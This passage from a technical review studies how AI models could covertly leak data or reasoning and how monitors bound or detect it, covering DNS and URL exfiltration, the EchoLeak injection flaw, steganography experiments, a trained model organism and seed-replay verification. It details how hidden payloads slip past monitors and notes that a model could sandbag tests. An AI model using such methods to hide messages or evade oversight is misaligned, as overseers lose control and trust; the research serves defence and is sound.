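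Much of what remained came from a few ordinary sources. In the session with the lowest total, spent reading a blog, the bound was 262 bytes for 136 requests. Timing accounted for 45 percent of it, the choice of links for 33 percent, typed text for 18 percent, and a single random number that a script had put in an address for the other 4 percent. Borders suggests having a trusted service on the network supply such numbers, so that the monitor can treat them as carrying no hidden information. He also suggests having a proxy delay requests by random amounts to blur their timing. The totals come from people using browsers from 2008 or 2009, so they don't transfer to AI agents. The method might suit agents better than people, because the software that runs an agent can record every page and tool result the agent receives.

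*Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS* (Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2013) applies the idea to DNS, the system computers use to look up the numerical address behind a name such as example.com. A lookup eventually reaches a server chosen by the domain's owner, so the name can carry data out of a network that blocks most other traffic. Paxson and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from a single lookup whether it carries hidden data. A computer that asks for one of two ordinary names each day could be sending one bit a day.

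Looking for strange domain names doesn't work as a way to detect hidden information, because legitimate traffic also contains many. On one day at a US national laboratory, computers made more than 76,000 lookups of names over 100 bytes long. Antivirus programs, music services and software licences all produced long strings of apparently random characters.

Paxson and colleagues collect all of one computer's lookups under one domain for a day. They compress the names, the lookup types and the intervals between lookups separately, trying three standard programs on each and keeping the smallest result. If the three resulting sizes add up to more than 4 kilobytes, an analyst investigates. The limit is sound because the compression is lossless. The original sequence can be recovered exactly, so two different sequences can't compress to the same file, and there are only about 2ⁿ⁺¹ files of *n*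 bits or fewer. A sender who stays under the limit can therefore choose among at most that many sequences, whatever code the receiver uses.

In tests with known hidden messages, the estimates were 5 to 11 percent above the true size. Across 230 billion real lookups, the method found 59 confirmed channels. Two of these were at the laboratory, where staff set them up to get free internet access from paid Wi-Fi hotspots. At sites where the method could follow individual computers, analysts had to check no more than about two new domains in a typical week. A cruder rule that only added up the length of all the names produced 200 times as many alerts.

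Like the web bound, a limit of four kilobytes a day defends against bulk theft. It still allows 32,768 bits, enough for 256 cryptographic keys. Lowering the limit to 256 bytes would leave room for 16 keys, and at one industrial laboratory it multiplied the analysts' work by 50. If that trend continued down to 16 bytes, the size of one key, the work would be about 2,000 times the original. The limit also applies separately to each computer and each domain, so it doesn't restrict the total that leaves a network.

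### A design with a limit of about five bits

Designers can set a much lower limit by deciding in advance what information may leave the system. *Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (Tiwari, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an advertising system in which a model inside the browser guesses a visitor's professional category. Advertisers receive the category but not the data behind it. The design assumes that the model may be malicious, because its supplier updates it every week and nobody can easily inspect the updates.

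The model runs in a compartment with no network access. It can only pass a label to a small program that changes rarely and whose code the website can check. This program compares the label with a fixed list, randomizes it and releases it at most once per site per week. The label has four parts. For seniority, which has five levels, the program keeps the model's answer with probability 0.83 and otherwise substitutes one of the other four at random. If a part has *C* options, the program keeps the answer with probability *p* and picks each alternative with probability *q*, the most that part can carry is

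log₂ *C* − *H*(*p*, *q*, …, *q*)

The first term is the capacity of a choice among *C* options without noise, and the second is the uncertainty that randomizing adds. For seniority, the result is 2.32 − 0.98 = 1.34 bits. At the noise setting that Tiwari and colleagues use, the same calculation gives the following limits for each part.

| Part of the label | Options | Bits without noise | Bits with noise |
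|---|---|---|---|
| Seniority | 5 | 2.32 | 1.34 |
| Job function | 10 | 3.32 | 1.45 |
| Size of organization | 4 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| Industry | about 20 | 4.32 | 1.26 |
| Total | | 12.0 | 5.3 |

The fixed list accounts for most of the reduction. It limits what the model can send to 12 bits, and the noise then removes more than half of that. Industry has twice as many options as job function but carries less information, because with 20 options the noise setting keeps the true answer only 51 percent of the time.

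At 5.3 bits per week, leaking a 128-bit key on one site would take at least 25 weeks. Tiwari and colleagues use the example of an 18-bit browser fingerprint, a set of technical details that can identify a device, which would take more than three weeks. Leaking either should be even harder in practice, because the program remembers its random choices and repeats them, which prevents an observer from averaging out the noise. The limit comes from a proof about the label, not from measuring a running system. It doesn't cover timing, which could reach an outsider only through the small checked program.

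An advertiser can tolerate a wrong seniority level one time in six, but an agent that books flights or copies order numbers can't randomize its answers this way. For most agent messages, only the fixed list is usable. Pandey and colleagues' standard texts for routing messages are such a list.

### What limits on agents' links leave open

Agents that read private documents and open web pages have already exposed data through web addresses. In 2025 Aim Security discovered EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. An email from an outsider could lead the assistant to put internal data into a web request without the recipient clicking on anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, repaired the service and reported no known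 attacks on customers. The flaw scored 7.5 in the US government's vulnerability database.

The same paper describes a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. In that case the request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers and network might have had no record of it. A monitor has to be where the agent's requests leave, which is usually at the provider for a hosted agent.

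If an agent can write any web address, 200 characters from a 64-symbol alphabet can hold 1,200 bits. Providers now restrict which addresses agents can open rather than trying to detect data inside them. OpenAI's system automatically opens only addresses that an independent crawler has already seen. OpenAI rejected the simpler rule of allowing only well-known websites, partly because many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses and partly because frequent warnings teach people to click through them. According to the documentation for Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can open only addresses that the user supplied or that earlier searches and fetches returned.

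Under both rules, the agent can still choose among permitted addresses. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on a security researcher's blog, notes that this choice can leak some information, as OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges. OpenAI's public account gives no figure in bits, but if the receiver can observe visits to *n* permitted addresses, one request conveys at most log₂ *n* bits, not counting any information carried by its timing.

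The limit is 4 bits per request with 16 addresses, about 10 with 1,000 and about 20 with a million, so a 128-bit key would take at least 32, 13 or 7 requests respectively. Without this restriction, the address in a single request could have held the whole key. Now the sender needs several requests, and the monitor can compare each one with the agent's task. An honest agent seldom has 1,000 equally good pages to choose from. If one page is the obvious choice 90 percent of the time, as in the earlier table, a sender who wants to stay undetectable can send only about 1.5 bits per request and needs at least 88 requests.

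The two rules differ in how easily a monitor can find *n*. Under Anthropic's rule, the permitted addresses are all in the record of the conversation, so the monitor can count them. Choosing one of 100 links returned by a search conveys at most 6.6 bits. However, outside pages supply many of the permitted addresses, which weakens the rule. Anthropic says that some risk remains and advises developers concerned about data theft to consider turning the tool off. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, reported in July 2026 that a researcher had found a flaw in the design. Under OpenAI's rule, a conversation cannot add to the crawler's index, but the index may be very large, and the monitor may not know which of its pages a particular receiver can observe.

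Embrace The Red suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in one session. This helps when few addresses are available, but with 1,000 addresses it reduces the capacity of 13 visits by only about 0.1 bits. Capping the number of visits is more effective, since five visits among 1,000 addresses can convey at most 50 bits. However, a sender can continue in the next session unless the cap carries over.

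When an address isn't on the list, the user may have to decide, and OpenAI's warning shows what information the third party would receive. The same mechanism covers searches in Deep Research and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. Users can make a sensible decision when they see their own email address in a link, but they can't tell whether 22 random characters are a page label or an encrypted password unless the software shows where the characters came from.

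## Encoding experiments: what models have managed to hide

Entropy limits how much a span can hide, but a model may be unable to use much of that capacity. To hide a payload, the model has to find words that fit both the open text and the code, and the receiver has to be able to recover the payload from them. Some researchers train a model to do this or attach a program that does the encoding. Others give an ordinary model only written instructions. The two approaches give very different results, so a monitor needs to know which one produced a figure before relying on it.

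### A model trained to hide bits

*Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, introduces a model called MEC-LLM. It is a model organism, meaning researchers deliberately gave it a dangerous ability in order to study it. They added a few layers to an existing language model and trained only those layers to approximate a minimum-entropy coupling, the method that hides the most information while remaining perfectly undetectable.

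MEC-LLM hides random 128-bit payloads, the size of a cryptographic key, at about 1.8 bits per token, so each payload takes about 71 tokens, or a short paragraph. But the receiver gets 12.8 percent of the bits wrong, or about 16 of the 128. If the errors are independent, all 128 bits arrive correctly about once in 40 million attempts.

A sender can correct errors by adding redundant bits, at the cost of a longer text. If errors are equally likely in both directions, each transmitted bit conveys

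1 − *H*(0.128) = 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 bits

where *H*(0.128) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities 0.128 and 0.872. The channel therefore delivers about 0.8 bits per token, not 1.8, and a 128-bit key needs at least 160 tokens.

The text is also not perfectly undetectable. A classifier given only the text reached an AUC of 0.62, and every classifier would score 0.5 if the text were perfectly undetectable. The AUC of any test on one text is at most ½ + *V* − *V*²/2, where *V* is the total variation distance, so an AUC of 0.62 means *V* is at least 0.13. A better classifier might show that *V* is larger.

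A classifier with an AUC of 0.62 is of little use on a single text. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with a 1 percent false alarm rate would catch about 3 percent of the texts that carry payloads. Averaging the scores of 30 independent texts from the same sender would raise the AUC to about 0.95 and the catch rate to about 50 percent. Someone could easily get a stolen key past this monitor in one or two paragraphs, but stealing model weights would take so many texts that the monitor would detect it.

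A classifier with access to the model's full output scores did much better, separating payload-bearing text from honest text with an AUC of 1.00. The earlier example of "quickly", "soon" and "promptly" helps explain why. Suppose a model writes "quickly" to encode a 0 and one of the other words to encode a 1. Over many random payloads, each word appears as often as it should. But whenever the model encodes a 1, it gives "quickly" a probability of zero instead of the honest 0.5. That zero is visible in the scores but not in the finished text, which contains only the chosen word.

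Whoever runs a model can record these scores, but an outsider reading its messages usually can't. The monitor also needs scores from a model that isn't hiding information, for comparison. These were available for MEC-LLM because the original model could be run without the added layers. If a model learned to hide information during ordinary training, there might be no clean copy to compare it with. Reasoning traces have the same baseline problem.

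Paraphrasing almost destroyed the channel. After another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrote the text, the receiver got 48.7 percent of the bits wrong, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers also built a complete version of the model organism that takes secrets from its own instructions and hides them in its output. They released it so that others could test defences against it.

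*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) discusses models that leak secrets in ordinary-looking text after fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). *LLMs Can Hide Text in Other Text of the Same Length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2026) shows that a modest open model on a laptop, with a program to do the encoding, can hide a paragraph inside another of equal length. This stays within the entropy ceiling because ordinary prose is predictable. A 100-token message with 3 bits of entropy per token contains only 300 bits, which just fits in another 100 tokens with the same entropy.

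### Ordinary models asked to hide digits

Early tests of ordinary models had more modest results. In a 2024 study of secret collusion by Motwani and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed a secret in up to 26 percent of attempts, according to *NEST* (Karpov, 2026). *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew et al., 2024) reports that models could hide up to about 4.6 bits in a message when told to. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 tended to drop hints that an accomplice would understand rather than use a true code.

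Models hide messages much better when they are given help. Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues (2025), in *The steganographic potentials of language models*, found only rudimentary abilities in the models they tested, but explicit guidance on how to encode a message improved those abilities markedly. Payloads reached 32 bits when sender and receiver had coordinated beforehand. Zolkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs*, found that models couldn't hide even short messages from a monitor under standard conditions, but could with extra help, such as private space for working or an agreed code.

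In *NEST*, Karpov tested 28 models from six families in more than 10,000 trials. Each model had to answer an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, while hiding a sequence of numbers in its answer. The instructions supplied the code, which allowed one digit per sentence. Where possible, Karpov switched off the models' separate reasoning, so they had to encode the numbers as they wrote.

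The table gives results for three of the strongest models, each based on 101 to 110 trials. The main figure is the share of trials in which every digit was correct. The figure in parentheses is the average share of hidden numbers that were correct. A number could have more than one digit.

| Digits to hide | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grok Code Fast | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54% (92%) | 37% (76%) | 24% (75%) |
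| 8 | 54% (78%) | 23% (65%) | 35% (64%) |
| 16 | 0% (29%) | 4% (36%) | 0% (24%) |
| 26 | 0% (19%) | 1% (20%) | 0% (18%) |

Luck can't explain the successes, since Karpov estimates that an ordinary answer would match four chosen digits about once in 100,000 trials. The errors also clustered in particular trials. Eight digits made up either four or eight numbers, so if each number had an independent 78 percent chance of being correct, all of them would be correct in at most 37 percent of trials. Opus 4.5 got them all right in 54 percent, which suggests that it either kept to the code throughout or lost its place and got much of the rest wrong.

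Four random digits contain 13.3 bits, but the digits in this test formed evenly spaced sequences such as 1, 2, 3, 4. Only 12 increasing sequences of four single digits are evenly spaced, so specifying one takes less than 4 bits. Four digits that form two larger numbers allow many more possibilities, but 13 bits is still an upper limit. A regular sequence is also easier to hide than a password, because the model can count instead of keeping track of arbitrary digits.

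Even if Opus 4.5 could hide random digits equally well, this would be an unreliable way to steal a key. Five eight-digit messages can hold a 128-bit key, but with a 54 percent success rate, all five would be correct only about 1 time in 22. The sender would have to repeat messages or add redundancy, which would give the monitor more text to examine.

The success rates also count correct encoding whether or not a monitor noticed it, so they don't measure undetected capacity. The code required every sentence to take one of ten forms. Judging by Karpov's figures, ordinary English sentences take one of those forms 55 to 60 percent of the time. At that rate, an eight-sentence answer with no payload would fit the code by chance about 1 time in 80. A monitor who knew the ten forms would gain about 0.55 nats of evidence per sentence, or 4.4 nats over eight sentences. Reaching the 9.2 nats needed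 when 1 text in 10,000 carries a payload would take about 17 sentences, and models had already become unreliable at about that length.

### Hiding a calculation

A model that can hide a finished answer may still be unable to hide the work that leads to it. To hide its reasoning, the model has to encode an intermediate step in text that appears unrelated, read it back and use it to compute the next step. Karpov tested this with arithmetic and school mathematics problems. In 83 trials with five models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, no model both solved the hidden problem and encoded its reasoning correctly.

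Some models ignored the instruction and reasoned openly, some refused, and others produced text that looked coded but contained no coherent message. GPT-5.2 gave two correct answers, but its encoding didn't work, so Karpov concluded that it had solved the problems without using the visible text.

Zero successes in 83 trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.5 percent. More importantly, the five models didn't include Opus 4.5, the strongest performer at hiding digits, so the experiment doesn't show what the best encoder of the time could do. It does show that hidden reasoning is harder than hiding a short sequence.

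Newer Claude Opus models also did better. Averaged over all lengths, the share of correct numbers rose from 43 percent for Opus 4 to 45 percent for Opus 4.1 and 55 percent for Opus 4.5. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4.1 did better than the newer GPT-5 series, which refused more often. GPT-5.2 refused in roughly half of its trials, so its low score reflects refusals as well as ability. In 6 of 644 trials, it stated that it wouldn't help with hidden encoding and then wrote an answer containing part of the sequence. A monitor therefore can't treat a refusal as proof that the rest of the message contains no hidden information.

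### Why a failed recovery doesn't show that nothing was hidden

Most experiments count a payload as hidden only if a receiver recovers it. If the receiver fails, the sender may have hidden nothing, or the receiver may have been unable to read what was there. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities. They had three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash) hide short phrases in 7,200 responses using six codes. Each model then tried to recover the phrases from its own responses. Separately, a program that knew the phrases searched each response for them using a fixed list of patterns.

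| Result | Responses |
|---|---|
| The receiver recovered the payload and the program found it encoded | 3,861 |
| The receiver recovered a payload that appeared openly in the text | 14 |
| The receiver recovered the payload but the program couldn't find it | 946 |
| The receiver failed but the program found the payload | 168 |
| The receiver failed and the program found nothing | 2,211 |

The receivers failed 2,379 times, and at least 168 of those responses, or 7 percent, contained the complete payload. The program could find only payloads that used a pattern on its list, and the list was evidently incomplete, since the program couldn't account for 946 successful recoveries, about one in five. A few of the other 2,211 responses, shown in the last row, may therefore contain payloads that neither the receiver nor the program could read.

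The program's list had been even less complete at first. Some of the codes specified how to turn letters into symbols but not how the symbols should appear in the text. Tailor and colleagues later found that models had often expressed the symbols through the lengths or first letters of words. Adding six such patterns to the list revealed payloads in 706 responses. To check for coincidences, the researchers used the same patterns to search 1,500 responses for unrelated phrases and found none. Allowing for sampling error, that implies at most about 14 coincidental matches in the full set of 7,200.

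Gemini wrote 675 of the 706 responses. The program found payloads in 43 percent of Gemini's responses with the original list, the lowest share of the three models, and in 71 percent of the same responses with the longer list, the highest share. For one code, the original program found no payload in the expected form in any of Gemini's 400 responses, yet Gemini recovered the payload from 331 of them. A monitor that searches only for known codes could miss payloads in the same way.

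Recovery also depends on which model decodes the response. Tailor and colleagues gave all three models the same 158 responses, most of them written by Gemini and all using one of the unexpected patterns. Gemini recovered 157 payloads, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 1. A monitor that used Claude as its decoder would have missed nearly all of these payloads. A copy of the sender would be a safer decoder, since it may share the sender's tendencies.

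Claude mainly had trouble finding the symbols. In a separate set of 72 responses, it recovered 5 payloads under the ordinary instructions and 57 once the researchers explained where to look. GPT-5.4-mini improved from 16 to 30 with the same help. When it received the correct symbols, it reconstructed all 72 payloads. A weak receiver may therefore need only a hint to become a good one, so its failures are weak evidence of what an accomplice who knows the pattern could recover.

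When recovery succeeds, by contrast, counting the recovered letters can overstate how many bits got through, because the receiver can fill in letters that the text didn't carry correctly. When the researchers changed one character of a hidden phrase, Gemini still returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases and the altered one in only 4. When they replaced the whole phrase, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. Gemini was reading the payload but correcting apparent spelling mistakes. The receiver couldn't correct a random key this way, because every character in it is equally plausible.

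Some responses failed because they were too short. One code required at least 2*L* − 1 sentences for a phrase of *L* letters, and 337 of GPT-5.4-mini's 400 responses had fewer. The model placed every letter correctly in 17 of the other 63. A limit on response length would have restricted this code in the same way.

### Results from newer models

Opus 4.5 is several generations old, and the newer evidence is mostly indirect. In *How does Fable 5.1 hide messages in images?*, Kezin, 13ryanC and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 to hide 50 short messages in drawings, without giving it a code. The model chose the same general kind of encoding for 33 of them. A new session of the model could recover some of the messages, although the two sessions had agreed on nothing beforehand. This supports Schroeder de Witt's suggestion that shared background knowledge can replace an earlier agreement,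 at least between copies of one model. A monitor could also use that shared knowledge to guess the code, by asking another copy how it would hide something. Drawings offer different choices from prose, so the result doesn't show how much information a sentence can hide.

Developers' published safety tests often measure something other than how much information a model can hide. *Covert Capabilities*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests in which a model has to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Under realistic settings, Mythos Preview succeeded about 4 to 5 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 3 percent for Opus 4.6. These percentages can't be converted into bits of hidden information, because a model can complete the side task without hiding a message.

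To hide a payload in its reasoning, a model would need to control the text of that reasoning, and other researchers have measured how well models can do this. In March 2026, OpenAI found that reasoning models struggled to control their reasoning text, even when told that someone was monitoring them. Larger models had more control, but control declined as the reasoning grew longer. By November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) had reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control.

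In December 2026, Taylor and colleagues similarly concluded from the UK AI Security Institute's tests that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. Leaving out a topic is easier than encoding hidden information, because no receiver has to recover anything.

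The same account reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about 6 minutes. A model with this ability has less need to hide its reasoning in text, because it can do more of the reasoning internally. A monitor looking for payloads in the trace would find none when the reasoning was internal, however good its statistics were. Karpov's two correct answers from GPT-5.2 were an early and much weaker example of this ability.

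### Achieved and possible rates

Two experiments used other kinds of channel. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) report a channel that carries one bit per reasoning step, or 4.4 to 6.4 bits per trace on average, though they didn't test whether a monitor would notice it. In the test by Dineen and colleagues, agents conveyed a confidential finding with 98.8 percent accuracy. The finding was one of four possibilities, so each short update carried up to two bits.

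The table compares these rates with the entropy such spans might have. The last column uses the measurements and worked examples from earlier sections, because the experiments didn't measure the entropy of their own spans.

| Experiment | Span | Payload per span, in bits | Entropy such a span might have, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEC-LLM | One token | 1.8, or 0.8 after errors | 0.26 to 3.6 |
| Karpov, Claude Opus 4.5 | One sentence | At most 3.3 | About 10 |
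| Zhou and May | One reasoning step | 1 | About 12.6 |
| Dineen and colleagues | One short update | 2, or about 1.9 after errors | About 10 per sentence |

On these figures, the ordinary models used roughly a tenth to a third of the available room. Part of the gap comes from the tests' design. Karpov's code could put at most one digit in a sentence, and the secret in the incident updates had only four possible values, so even a perfect sender couldn't have conveyed more. The rates therefore don't measure the most these models could hide.

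How close MEC-LLM comes to the entropy limit depends heavily on the text. The entropy range in the table comes from Yang and colleagues' measurements of aligned and raw models at the start of a response. At 3.6 bits of entropy per token, MEC-LLM's 0.8 bits would be less than a quarter of the limit. At 0.26 bits, no sender could deliver 0.8 bits per token and remain undetectable. If an operator used a model only for narrow, predictable tasks, the model would have to hide fewer bits per token or leave clearer evidence.

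The proofs about long payloads showed that a program that controls the random draws can hide nearly as much information as the output's entropy allows. Monitors should therefore base their limits on entropy, not on the best rate an ordinary model has achieved so far.

### What prompted tests cannot establish

A model that hides a payload on request has at least that much ability, but one that fails may have used a poor code, refused or not followed the instructions. The improvement that Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues found with explicit guidance, and GPT-5.2's refusals, both show that a test can underestimate what a model can do. Even a model's best prompted result is weak evidence of what it could learn through training. MEC-LLM hid more per token than the ordinary models because its training optimised for that.

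Ordinary training might also encourage concealment without anyone intending it. Skaf and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, penalised models for using certain strings in their reasoning. The models learned to substitute other strings while still solving the task the same way. Karpov disputes the word "steganographic" because the substitutes were readable symbols with new meanings, which a monitor could discover by questioning the model. True steganography conceals the existence of a code. The experiment still shows that training pressure on visible reasoning can change what the words in it mean.

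Karpov's review lists several failed attempts to produce or find hidden codes that models develop on their own. Reinforcement learning didn't lead an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to invent secret messages, or a much smaller Qwen model to reason in cipher. Fabien Roger trained Claude 3.7 to use paraphrased reasoning and detected no encoded reasoning in the original. If the original's exact wording had carried hidden steps, paraphrasing should have removed them. These results make it less likely that ordinary training produces elaborate codes by accident, but the models are older than current systems and the training was shorter.

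A test in which the researcher supplies the payload, the code and the reason to hide the message also can't show how often a model would choose to hide something on its own. A model that wanted to keep this ability secret could deliberately do badly on the test. In *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) are looking for the ability indirectly, through how training on one task affects performance on another, so that the assessment doesn't depend only on how well the model hides messages when asked.

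Finally, the researchers in these experiments knew what the sender was trying to hide. Tailor and colleagues' program could search for a particular phrase, so a match was strong evidence. A monitor that doesn't know the phrase has to judge whether the text it extracts is a message, and it will raise more false alarms as it tries more patterns. If each pattern produced something that looked like a message in 1 out of 1,000 honest texts, a monitor that tried 100 independent patterns would flag almost 10 percent of honest texts. Trying more patterns would catch more codes but would also require a stricter standard for each match.

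## Replay experiments: checking output against the model's own sampling

A monitor that relies on statistics has to allow for everything an honest system might have written, but one that also knows the model, the prompt and the random seed can work out what the honest system would have written. In the earlier example, a model gives "quickly", "soon" and "promptly" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random number 0.62 selects "soon". The choice has 1.49 bits of entropy for someone who sees only the text, but none for someone who also knows the random number, because that number determines the word.

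The proofs of perfect undetectability still hold, since they cover tests on the output alone. A sender who follows the three probabilities exactly but ignores the random number will write the prescribed word only 38 percent of the time. Ten such choices would all match about once in 16,000 attempts.

### How the replay check works

Rinberg and colleagues describe a replay check with four steps:

1. The API server, a gateway that handles all communication between users and the server that runs the model, logs each prompt and response, along with the seed and the versions of the model and code.
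2. A trusted verification server picks some of the logged responses and feeds each one, with its prompt, through its own copy of the model. A single pass gives the scores for the next token at every position.
3. The verification server regenerates the random numbers from the seed and works out which token they prescribe at each position.
4. It compares the prescribed tokens with the ones in the log.

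The model rereads the text that was actually sent, so a mismatch at one token doesn't disrupt the comparison at later ones. A replay is also often three to five times as fast as generating the original response, because the model reads finished text instead of writing it.

Many systems don't draw tokens from a line between 0 and 1. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, adds a random number *g*ᵢ, scaled by the temperature *T*, to each token's score *z*ᵢ. It then picks the token with the largest total:

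*z*ᵢ + *T* *g*ᵢ

The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so each token wins with exactly the probability the model gave it. The seed fixes every *g*ᵢ and therefore the winner. The margin is the gap between the two largest totals.

### Why some honest tokens don't match

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 again gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of such additions, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is processing together. The effect on the scores is usually too small to matter, but it can change which token scores highest when two are nearly tied.

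Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial models' outputs vary even at temperature zero, when there is no random draw. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through the model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero gave 80 different outputs. In *DiFR*'s own experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed, usually only two or three tokens were possible.

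Much of the noise comes from the way a service runs the model. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt and seed 1,000 times and mapped where the responses diverged. About 5 percent of the points in the map had more than one continuation. When they ran a small Llama model on their own machine, only 0.2 percent did.

Asking a model for something random doesn't let a sender hide much more information. One of the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B a list of 99 random numbers and asked for another. Ten runs at temperature zero gave only two different answers. Replay is therefore useful for random identifiers in web addresses, which no feasible statistical test can distinguish from an encrypted payload. It can check an identifier token by token if the model wrote it. If another program generated the identifier, the monitor needs that program's records.

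### A limit on what a compromised server can send

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* suggests that developers cap the total data leaving their servers, which may make stealing a model's weights impractical because the file is so large. But a company that sells access to a model can't cap its responses very tightly, because the service is to send text. Rinberg and colleagues therefore asked how much hidden information those responses could carry if a trusted server replayed them.

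They set the problem up as a game. The sender has full control of the server that runs the model and receives a string of *n* random bits, which stands in for the weights. The sender must write a response from which an accomplice can recover the whole string. The monitor reads the response, knows the seed and either raises an alarm or lets the response through. A monitoring rule is secure if it rarely flags honest responses and the accomplice does hardly better than guessing the string, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

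The game assumes that the sender can't alter the logs, predict which responses the monitor will replay, use another channel such as timing, or choose the seed. A sender who could choose the seed would have some control over the output even if every token matched the replay, so a trusted system has to supply the seed and limit retries.

The most general limit on hidden information holds even if the accomplice knows the seed. Rounding noise makes some responses possible besides the one the seed prescribes, each with some probability. Suppose the monitor accepts only responses with a probability of at least 2⁻ʳ. Since probabilities can't add up to more than 1, at most 2ʳ responses can pass, and choosing among them conveys at most *r* bits. With a cutoff of 1 in 1,024, an accepted response can carry at most 10 bits.

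A lower limit applies if the accomplice doesn't know the seed and the sender has little time to search for convenient responses. If a fraction *p* of positions have *q* acceptable tokens and the rest have only one, the payload is at most about

*p* log₂ *q*

bits per token. With three acceptable tokens at 2 percent of positions, that is 0.03 bits. An even stricter design reveals each random number only after the server has committed to the previous token, which prevents the sender from looking ahead.

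### Scoring each token

To apply these limits, the monitor has to judge whether rounding noise could explain a mismatch. In the three-word example, the boundary between "quickly" and "soon" is at 0.5. If the random number is 0.501, a tiny rounding error could change "soon" to "quickly". At 0.62, the error would have to be far larger than is plausible. The score estimates how likely the written token is, given the seed and a normal amount of noise. For models that use the Gumbel method, the score depends on how far the written token's total fell below the winner's.

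In tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, about 0.1 percent of correctly sampled tokens received the worst score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second check, which uses the token's rank among the model's raw scores before the random numbers are added.

| Class | Condition | Most information the token could carry |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Good score | log₂ of the number of tokens with good scores at that position |
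| Suspicious | Poor score, but among the top 8 raw scores | 3 bits |
| Dangerous | Poor score and a lower rank | About 16 bits, a choice from the whole vocabulary |

The experiments used four models and 500 prompts from real conversations, with responses of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information a sender could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the maximum, while classifying fewer than 0.01 percent of honest tokens as dangerous. This false alarm rate is low because a token with a poor score but a high rank is classified only as suspicious, not dangerous. The results were slightly weaker with prompts of up to 12,000 tokens.

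Cutting the payload to 0.5 percent makes a theft take at least 200 times as long, so one that would have taken two days would take more than a year. But this assumes the sender could otherwise use any token in the vocabulary, which would produce gibberish that a much simpler monitor could catch. If the maximum is 16 bits per token, 0.5 percent is 0.08 bits. Yang and colleagues measured the entropy of ordinary text at 0.26 to 3.6 bits per token at the start of a response, so replay slows a sender who writes plausible text by a factor of roughly 3 to 45. The slowdown could be greater, because 0.08 bits is an upper limit and Rinberg and colleagues expect real senders to achieve much less.

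### Why single-token alarms fail over time

Even a false alarm rate of 0.01 percent per token would produce about seven false alarms over 250 responses of 280 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a monitor that raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. It raised a false alarm within 250 honest responses in 98.4 percent of trials with one model and in every trial with the other three.

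The same rule never caught a sender who didn't know the seed, because that sender's tokens all ranked near the top and were therefore rated suspicious but never dangerous. Rinberg and colleagues did not specify how to combine the ratings of many tokens, so this result shows a problem with the simplest way of using their score.

Counting the responses that contain any mismatch is less useful, because between 41 and 87 percent of honest responses contained at least one, depending on the model. A monitor can learn more from the size of the margin at each mismatch. Honest mismatches occurred at 10 to 40 percent of the closest ties and at fewer than 0.1 percent of positions with the widest margins. A sender who doesn't know the seed can't tell which positions are close ties, so some of its mismatches fall at wide-margin positions, where honest ones almost never occur.

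### Multiplying evidence across responses

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues asked seven yes-or-no questions about whether each response contained a mismatch with a margin above a certain threshold. The lowest threshold was zero. They used 125 honest responses to choose the thresholds and another 125 to calculate *q*, a cautious upper estimate of how often an honest response gives a "yes".

For each question, the monitor keeps a running number that starts at 1. After every response, it multiplies the number by

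1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

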